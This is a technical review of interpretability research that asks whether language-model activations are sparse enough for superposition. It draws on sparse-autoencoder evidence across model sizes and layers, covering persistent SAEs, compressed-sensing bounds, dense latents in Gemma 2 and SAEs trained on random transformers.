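The Gemma 2 SAEs are well suited to comparing model sizes fairly. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents just under halfway through each model, at layer 12 of 26 in the 2B model, layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model and layer 22 of 46 in the 27B model. The SAEs are all the same type, and each was trained on 8 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Each layer has SAEs at several levels of sparsity, so researchers could compare L0 at equal FVU.

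The 9B and 27B models would be especially useful to compare because they have almost the same number of layers, so a difference between them would more likely come from hidden size than from depth, although training could also contribute. In discussing their sparsity-fidelity curves, Lieberum and colleagues compare sites within a layer but not the models.

The researchers chose L0 in advance for Gemma 3, so the model sizes have to be compared by their FVU at the same L0. If the FVU at an L0 of 100 rises from the 270M model to the 27B one, the larger models need more active latents for the same quality. Dictionary width and relative depth would also have to match.

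The reconstruction errors reported by Zeng and colleagues are the best numbers for this question, since they don't depend on the threshold used to count features. The larger Llama model's SAE has twice as many latents as the smaller model's, and twice as many active at once, but its error is higher (0.30 versus 0.24). The larger Qwen model's SAE has four times as many of both, and its error is also higher (0.21 versus 0.17). More latents and more active latents should each reduce the error, so matching the smaller model's error would take even more of them.

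This suggests that Llama-3.1-8B needs more than 128 active latents to match what Llama-3.2-1B achieves with 64, and that Qwen2.5-7B needs more than 128 to match what Qwen2.5-0.5B achieves with 32. In both families, the number of active latents would have to grow faster than the hidden size, but Deng and colleagues found that the number of active features in token embeddings grew more slowly than the embedding size. These embeddings contain no context, though, so middle layers could well behave differently.

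The larger SAEs may not have finished training. All four were trained on about 100 million tokens, but Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is its number of latents. By that rule, an SAE with twice as many latents needs about 1.5 times as much text, and one with four times as many needs about 2.3 times as much. The larger models' SAEs also covered 15 to 17 layers, compared with 9 to 13 for the smaller models. Both factors would raise the error for the larger models.

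*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses ordinary BatchTopK SAEs as baselines for a new design, and these baselines allow a comparison between models at equal L0. With 16,384 latents and about 20 active per token, the baseline SAE for layer 8 of Pythia-160M had an FVU of 0.069. The one for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.271, almost four times as high.

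Pythia's FVU is probably misleading because of the dominant direction in the model's middle layers, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that the larger model has more features active. If that direction accounts for 87% of the variance at layer 8 and the SAE reproduces it perfectly, the SAE misses about 53% of the remaining variance. Pythia may then be no easier to describe than Gemma once we exclude that direction, depending on how much of Gemma's variance also lies along a dominant direction.

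### Features that last longer

The number of features active at once depends on how often features switch on and how long they stay on:

average number active = features switching on per token × average duration in tokens

If ten features switch on at each token and stay active for three tokens on average, 30 are active at once. Increasing that average to four tokens would raise the number to 40 and, with 10,000 features in total, the average density from 0.3% to 0.4%. Larger models could therefore have denser features because the features stay active for longer, even if they don't switch on more often.

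Luo and colleagues designed an SAE that learns how long each latent should last. An ordinary SAE processes each token separately. In a persistent SAE, each latent has a state that carries over from one token to the next:

state = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activation

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Each latent has its own λ, learned in training, between 0 and 0.999, and latents with a higher λ fade more slowly. A tenth of the state remains after one token if λ is 0.1, while half remains after six or seven tokens if λ is 0.9. The latents with the highest λ mostly responded to the subject of a passage, such as cosmology, while those with low values responded to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No.".

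They trained these SAEs on ten models: seven Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama-3.1-8B. The median λ generally increased with model size. The Spearman correlation between model size and median λ, which compares only their rankings, was 0.927 across all ten models and 0.893 within Pythia. In Pythia, the median rose from 0.125 in the smallest model to 0.338 in the largest, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.445 to 0.622.

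This trend is larger than the effect of the training settings the researchers varied. Starting λ from different values in Pythia-160M gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain the trend within that family.

The typical latent is still very short-lived. In Pythia-12B, the median latent keeps about a third of its state after one token and a ninth after two. Even at the 95th percentile for persistence, a latent loses half of its state within two tokens.

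#### Why this doesn't measure density

Every SAE in the comparison used k = 20. In an ordinary SAE, k fixes the average number of active latents, so latents that lasted twice as long would have to switch on half as often. In a persistent SAE, k limits only the new activations, and old ones can remain in the state. The number of new activations is therefore the same for every model, so the experiment can't show whether features switch on as often in a large model as in a small one.

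The state could contain more active latents in larger models, since nothing fixes their number. Luo and colleagues report an average of 475.5 non-zero values per token in Pythia-160M and 559.5 in Gemma 2 2B. But a state that halves at every token never reaches zero, so these averages depend partly on the cutoff below which a value counts as zero. Most of the values are also tiny, and in both models the 80 largest reconstructed the activations as well as the full state did.

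A shortage of active latents could also raise λ. Suppose that a small model has 20 features active on each token and a large one has 60. If only 20 new latents can activate on each token, the large model's SAE can improve its reconstruction by keeping some latents from previous tokens, which don't count toward the 20. Training would then tend to raise λ, even if features lasted equally long in both models. The trend would still be evidence that larger models have more active features, but not that their features last longer.

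The fixed dictionary width has a similar effect. If larger models have more features, 16,384 latents cover a smaller fraction of them, and the SAE may learn broad features in place of specific ones. A latent for medical text usually stays active longer than a latent for the word "aorta".

Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to keep track of distant context, but they leave testing this to future work. Their experiment with ordinary SAEs doesn't clearly support it. Adding back a weighted copy of the previous token's latents removed 0.89% of the SAE's remaining error in Pythia-160M and 0.40% in Gemma 2 2B, so the effect was larger in the smaller model. But Gemma's SAE started with almost four times as much error, so as a share of the total variance, the reduction was larger in Gemma.

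A better test would use ordinary SAEs with the same FVU in each model, and measure both how often latents switch on and how many tokens they stay on. The Pythia family could also separate the effect of hidden size from that of depth. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but Pythia-1.4B has twice the hidden size. Pythia-1B has the same hidden size as Pythia-1.4B but only 16 layers. If features last longer because models are wider, the 1B and 1.4B models should have similar results, whereas if depth is responsible, the 410M and 1.4B models should have similar results.

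### Do larger models repeat more features across layers?

The number of features in a whole model also depends on how many features its layers share. Lawson and colleagues trained multi-layer SAEs on Pythia models and found that latents were active at more layers in the larger models. This fits their finding that the residual stream changes less from one layer to the next as models grow. Adding up the latents for every layer would therefore overcount distinct features more in a large model than in a small one.

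Part of this could be an effect of depth. A feature that is present for a third of the network covers two layers in a six-layer model and eight in a 24-layer model. To find out whether features persist longer in larger models apart from this effect, researchers would have to measure persistence as a fraction of depth or compare models with the same number of layers.

Ghilardi and colleagues sorted similar layers into groups, and the number of groups also seems to follow depth more closely than parameter count. The average group has about two and a half layers in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, although Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters. The average is 1.8 in Pythia-160M, which has a smaller hidden size than the other two. Three models aren't enough to separate the effects of depth and parameter count, and the groups depend on how similar layers must be to share an SAE.

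We can't tell from any of this whether the total number of features grows with model size. A model with twice as many layers and twice as much overlap between them could have the same number of distinct features, or more if each layer has a larger set of its own.

### More dimensions also mean less interference

Larger models may predict text better because they represent more features, but a larger hidden size can also help by reducing interference between the features a model already has.

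Two random directions in an m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Suppose s other features are active on a token, all with strength 1, independent random signs and random directions. Together they add an average squared error of s/m to the reading of any one feature. With 50 others active, this is 0.098 at a hidden size of 512 and 0.012 at 4,096. The typical error falls from about 31% of a feature's strength to 11%, even though the number of features stays the same.

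In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this effect in a small artificial network based on the one Elhage and colleagues used. They varied the number of dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

With little superposition, the network represents only the most common features. Adding dimensions lets it represent more features, so the loss depends on how common the omitted features are. With strong superposition, the network represents all or nearly all features, and most of the loss comes from their overlap. The loss then falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

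They found that several families of open language models also behave as if they have strong superposition, and that their loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the hidden size. If that is right, much of the benefit of a wider model comes from representing the same features with less interference. Wider models may also have new features, but we can't infer that from their lower loss.

Their direct evidence of overlap in language models comes from the vectors that score output tokens. The vocabulary fixes the number of these vectors, so they can't show whether the middle layers of a larger model have more features. Real models differ not only in hidden size but also in depth and training, which both affect the loss.

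Interference falls with hidden size only if the number of active features grows more slowly. If a model with twice as many dimensions also has twice as many active features, s/m stays the same. The Llama and Qwen errors suggest that the number of active latents has to grow at least as fast as the hidden size to maintain quality, which would cancel the reduction in interference. Deng and colleagues' results for token embeddings point the other way. Both could be right if extra dimensions make individual tokens easier to tell apart in the first layers, while the middle layers use the extra room to keep more information about the context.

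## In which layers is the sparsity assumption best satisfied?

Interference depends on how many features are active relative to the number of dimensions, so a middle layer can have several times as many active features as an early one and still be sparse enough for superposition. In GPT-2 small, the first layers seem to be well within the most relevant limits. The layers with the highest L0 are so close to those limits that whether they are sparse enough depends on constants nobody knows. The last layers are the hardest to judge, because they have fewer active latents than the peak in GPT-2 small but a larger number of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B.

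### How rare do features have to be?

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on five features. The networks kept only two of them when the features were dense and all five when they were rare. In between, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept the four most important features in two pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension and pointing in opposite directions along it.

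Shi and colleagues calculate what such a pair costs. If each feature is active with probability p, a decoder that reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other explains this share of each feature's variance:

1 − p/(1 − p)

When features share a dimension, a nonlinear decoder explains 99.7% of their variance at a density of 0.29%, the average in Bloom's layer 9 SAE. That share falls to 89% for features active on 10% of tokens, 57% at 30%, and zero at 50%. Sharing a dimension therefore loses almost none of an average latent's variance but much of a dense one's. A linear decoder explains only half of the variance however rare the features are, because it can't set negative values to zero.

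Each real feature presumably overlaps slightly with thousands of others rather than completely with one. If so, the total number of features active at once matters more than the density of any single feature.

### How many dimensions do the active features need?

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them, given that most of the numbers are zero. In a language model, the list holds the strengths of all n features, and the d dimensions of the activation are the weighted sums. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, explain, classical results show that a number of dimensions on the order of

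k ln(n/k)

is enough to recover any combination of k active features exactly. The total number of features matters little, because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 50 active features, ten times as many features in total would add about 115 to this figure.

This kind of recovery requires the decoder to search all the combinations of strengths that would produce the activation for the one with the smallest total. A neuron in the next layer can't do that, since it only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions one fixed linear readout needs to recover every feature, within some error ε, for every possible combination of k active ones. They prove that on the order of k² ln n dimensions are enough and at least (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. The requirement is nearly quadratic in the number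 of active features, while the total number of features can still be exponentially large. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much.

The k² factor comes from assuming the worst case, in which all k active features interfere in the same direction. To keep their total interference below ε, each overlap has to be smaller than ε/k. Fitting n directions with overlaps that small takes on the order of ln n/(ε/k)² = k² ln n/ε² dimensions.

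Usually, though, some of the interference is positive and some negative. The sum of k overlaps with random signs is only about √k times as large as one overlap. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses this to show that if the feature directions are random, on the order of k ln n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work on a typical input.

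In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036. Bloom's SAEs have an L0 of 12 at layer 0 and 71 at layer 9. Seventy-one overlaps of that size would add up to 2.6 if they all had the same sign, far more than the feature's own signal of 1, but to about 0.3 if their signs were random. Twelve overlaps would add up to 0.43 with the same sign and about 0.13 with random signs.

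Overlap can also be useful. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to detect. The same overlap would interfere with processing a text about Christmas in July. A layer could therefore handle ordinary text well and still fail on unusual combinations.

#### Computing takes more room than storing

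A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it reads. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are active. In one construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and activates if at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both features in a pair shows whether both are active, with some interference from other features.

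By one estimate, a layer with d dimensions can store and compute with roughly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. It could store far more if it didn't have to compute with them. For GPT-2 small, d² is about 590,000, which is 24 times the width of Bloom's SAE at each layer.

Density is more of a problem for computing with features than for storing them. The 12 features active at layer 0 form 66 pairs, while the 71 active at layer 9 form 2,485. In a version of the construction whose inputs are also in superposition, the bound on output interference grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, instead of √k. The bound would then rise almost sixfold from layer 0 to layer 9, instead of 2.4-fold. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a real layer computes only some of the possible combinations.

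### A rough test on GPT-2 small

The table applies these ideas to the L0 values in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, where n = 24,576 latents.

| Layer | L0 (k) | k ln(n/k) | Twice that | False positives from one linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 93 | 186 | 1 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 135 | 270 | 17 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 219 | 438 | 200 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 416 | 831 | 1,230 |
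| 10 | 53.79 | 329 | 659 | 720 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 357 | 713 | 880 |

The figure for layer 0 is 12% of the model's 768 dimensions, and the figure for layer 9 is 54%. These are only rough scales, because Garg and colleagues give no constant for k ln(n/k). Some versions of the theorem for random directions have a leading constant of 2, which would put layer 9 at 831 and layer 8, which the table leaves out, at 776. Only these two layers would exceed the model's width.

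The last column estimates how many inactive features a single linear readout would wrongly register as active. The estimate assumes random directions, a strength of 1 for every active feature, a cut-off of 0.5 and normally distributed total interference. Vompa's simulations with up to 24 active features support the normal approximation when failures are rare. The readout would produce about one false positive per token at layer 0 and 1,230 at layer 9, where 71 features are active.

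GPT-2 small works, so this can't be an accurate description of layer 9. Either the directions are much better than random, or the model tolerates a lot of interference, or the latents aren't its real features. But a simple readout does get worse quickly as L0 rises. Between the two layers, L0 rises sixfold and the number of false positives rises more than a thousandfold.

#### How far to trust the test

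The values of k come from SAEs with the same sparsity penalty at every layer, which may inflate L0 in the later layers. If the true L0 at layer 9 were 50, k ln(n/k) would be 310. The values of k could also be too low, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that many SAEs have too few active latents. At an L0 of about 150, k ln(n/k) would reach 768. L0 is also an average, so some tokens will have many more active latents than the table assumes.

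The total number of features matters less. With a million features instead of 24,576, the figure for layer 9 would be 679, and it would reach 768 at about 3.5 million. The dictionary width could also be larger than the true number of features if, as Michaud and colleagues fear, SAEs use many latents to cover one continuous feature.

The theory differs most from a real model in assuming random directions, whereas a real model learns its directions during training. Learned directions can't overlap much less on average than random ones. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between directions, and for 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions it is only 3% below the expected value for random ones. But training can affect which features overlap. If features that never occur together, such as two different phrases, get similar directions, the overlap does no harm. SAE directions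 can also overlap more than random ones, because latents that result from feature splitting often point in similar directions.

The quadratic bound doesn't settle which layers are sparse enough either. At layer 0, k² ln n is about 1,500, so even the embedding seems unlikely to meet the requirement for every possible combination of features. It doesn't have to, because a position holds only one token and most combinations never occur. The matching lower bound doesn't prove that layer 9 is too dense, because with 71 active features and an error of 0.5, it applies only if there are more than 7 million features.

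The test is therefore better for ranking layers than for deciding whether any of them passes. It can also show when a layer with a higher L0 doesn't have less room. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest an L0 of about 200 with 32,768 latents. This gives a figure of about 1,020, which is 44% of the model's 2,304 dimensions, a lower share than at layer 9 of GPT-2 small.

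### Which layers have dense latents?

Average L0 can hide features that are active on a large share of tokens. For each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, Sun and colleagues measured the share of latents that are active on more than 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens.

The number of latents just above the 5% and 10% thresholds jumps in some of layers 0 to 4, with no similar jumps at 20% or 30%. Many of these latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call meaningful words. Others track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and these are most common before layer 10. It makes sense for such features to be dense, because every token has a position and predicting a full stop requires information about how long the sentence has been running.

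The share of dense latents is very stable from layer 5 to layer 23 at all four thresholds. Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mark the current topic, but the topic each one marks differs from text to text. One pair of latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

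Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the model's activations along their directions and using another language model to judge which topic the continuation matched. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge's answers were uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may therefore work like storage slots whose contents change from text to text. That would be a problem both for sparsity and for the idea that a feature has one fixed meaning.

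The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers. In the final layer, layer 25, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. Twenty-one of these are dense, and they make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. The densities of seven of them, for the letters R, M, T, D, I, U and C, add up to 0.99. If only the latent for the correct first letter were active, these seven letters would have to begin almost every token, so the model is probably representing several candidates at once. Another 40% of the dense latents lie partly in directions with little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens, including the ones that seem to control the model's confidence.

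The count of dense latents overstates the number of dense directions. Most latents with a density above 30% have a partner that points the opposite way, because latents can't be negative and the SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If all 105 in layer 25 were paired, they would cover about 52 directions. Giving each direction its own dimension would use only about 2% of the model's 2,304 dimensions. A few dozen dense features violate the sparsity assumption, but the other features in the layer could still share dimensions.

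The evidence that the density is real is strongest in layer 25. Sun and colleagues removed the dense directions there and trained a new SAE, which learned fewer dense latents than a control SAE trained after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that weren't dense. The control still learned many. The result was the same at two dictionary widths, but they didn't report this experiment for the middle layers. They also explained fewer than half of all dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

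### Does a frequency penalty remove dense features?

McDougall and colleagues used a penalty to eliminate latents with a density above 10% from their Gemma 3 SAEs. The penalty could only change how the SAEs describe the models, not the models themselves.

An SAE under this penalty can split a feature that is active on half of all tokens among at least five latents, each active on up to 10% of tokens. For example, a latent for the start of a sentence might become separate latents for novels, news articles and computer code. The SAE can also leave the feature out, which increases the reconstruction error. Neither outcome would be visible in L0, because McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs towards fixed L0 targets.

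There are still good reasons to use the penalty. If some dense latents are mixtures of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect, penalising them could separate the mixtures. Other dense latents may come from the training setup. Bloom found that dense latents had made earlier SAEs look deceptively good, and that they seemed less common when the decoder's constant offset started at a typical activation. If the offset is badly placed, the SAE might keep a latent active all the time to correct it.

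We could find out what happened to a dense feature by training SAEs with and without the penalty at the same L0, then using a probe to predict a property such as position in the sentence from each reconstruction. If the probe works equally well on both, the penalised SAE has split the feature, but if the probe works worse on the penalised SAE's reconstruction, that SAE has left out part of the feature.

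### What do SAEs leave unexplained?

If part of an activation isn't a sparse sum of directions, we expect it to end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. In Bloom's SAEs, this error grows from the embedding to layer 10 and then falls. But this error can also consist of sparse features that the dictionary is too small to include.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to tell these apart in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they checked whether a linear probe on the original activation can predict the squared length of the SAE's error. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features at right angles to each other, each either on or off. Its squared length is then the sum of the squared sizes of the missing features that are on. A linear probe can read each of those features from the activation, so it can also predict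 the total.

For SAEs with an L0 of about 50, the probe explained little of the variation in error length in the first few layers. It explained 80% to 95% through most of the network, with a slight dip past the middle, and much less in the last few layers. By this test, errors in the middle layers look largely like missing features, unlike those in the first and last few layers.

The low percentages in the early layers don't mean that the SAEs describe those layers poorly, because the percentages don't measure how much of each layer is left unexplained. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, knowing which token was present predicted the error's length better than the linear probe did. The SAEs there may handle some tokens worse than others, in a way that a linear probe can't capture. The drop in the last layers is more worrying for the sparsity assumption, because it coincides with the increase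 in dense latents.

Engels and colleagues also predicted the error itself from the activation, and called the part they couldn't predict nonlinear error. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed about the same as SAEs got wider, but shrank as L0 increased. We would expect this if part of the activation is too dense for the SAE's L0. In two other layers of each model, nonlinear error fell slightly with width, although few SAEs were available for those layers. Widening the SAE may therefore reduce nonlinear error least near the middle of the model.

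They found some evidence that nonlinear error has a different kind of structure. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error at layer 20 had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Neither SAE did well, so the difference is one of degree. Both kinds of error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

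The SAE's encoder could also be the problem. Vompa points out that a standard encoder reads all its latents in a single step, so it has the same limits as a linear readout, while a transformer could separate overlapping features over several layers. A layer could then hold more active features than an SAE can detect. At layer 20, Engels and colleagues tested a stronger method that kept the SAE's directions but searched for the best combination of them for each activation. It reduced the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. So the encoder doesn't seem to be the main problem there, unless training with a weak encoder had already produced the wrong directions.

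### Would an SAE find sparsity in anything?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that SAEs are built to produce sparse descriptions. A TopK SAE with k = 50 has at most 50 active latents per token whatever data we give it, and people are good at finding meanings for the results.

Two experiments show that this is a real concern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. By an automated measure, the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar, across layers and model sizes. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained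 ones on several common evaluations.

High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model learned. The activations may still be sparse, because text is sparse before any model processes it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and a random transformer gives each token its own vector, which an SAE could describe with a single latent. Random layers can also create new features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the combination of any two sparse features from a sufficiently wide random layer. So an SAE trained on a random transformer may be finding real sparse structure that didn't come from training.

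SAEs also don't describe all data equally well. Gao and colleagues found that adding latents barely reduced the error on random noise. The measure Deng and colleagues used on BERT distinguished sparse data from three kinds of non-sparse data.

The near-random directions are harder to dismiss, because an SAE with many active latents can fit almost anything to some extent. We can estimate this effect for Bloom's SAEs by taking 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, choosing the ones that best match an arbitrary vector, and fitting their strengths. Twelve directions explain about 17% of the vector's squared length and 71 explain about 49%, though a better way of choosing them would explain more. Bloom's SAEs explain 99% of the variance at layer 0 and 92% at layer 9. The layer 0 result is much further from what random directions could achieve, so the objection is weakest there.

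This objection applies more strongly to the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why they differ from the early ones. In untrained models, intrinsic dimension has no peak in the middle layers, and Pythia-160M's dominant direction is absent, so at least some of the change with depth comes from training. The most useful control would compare L0 at the same FVU in every layer of a trained model and a copy with random weights. If L0 rose just as much with depth in the random copy, the rise would reflect the architecture mixing information from more and more tokens rather than learned features.

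### Early, middle and late layers

Early layers satisfy the sparsity assumption best. Confidence in this is high for the embedding and the next two or three layers of GPT-2 small, where few latents are active, the reconstruction is nearly complete, and random directions would do far worse. Confidence is moderate for larger models, because Gemma 2 2B has some moderately dense latents in its first five layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the SAE error was higher at layer 8 than at layers 16 and 24.

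**Middle layers** are probably still sparse enough for superposition, but by a smaller margin. We are moderately confident that they are denser than the first layers, because L0, reconstruction error and measurements without SAEs mostly agree. We have low confidence that they are within the limits for a simple linear readout, which depends on how well training arranges the directions and how much of the persistent error is dense structure. Hänni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still open whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse, and this still fairly describes the middle layers.

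**Late layers** could satisfy the assumption better or worse than middle layers, and any ranking deserves low confidence. GPT-2 small has fewer active latents in its last two layers than at layer 9. In Gemma 2 2B, dense latents become more common in the last two layers, and there is good evidence that those in the final layer reflect the model itself. Both patterns could occur in the same network if its last layers drop many sparse features and add a few dozen dense ones that control the output. The sparsity assumption would then hold for most features in a late layer but fail for some of those with the most influence on the next token.
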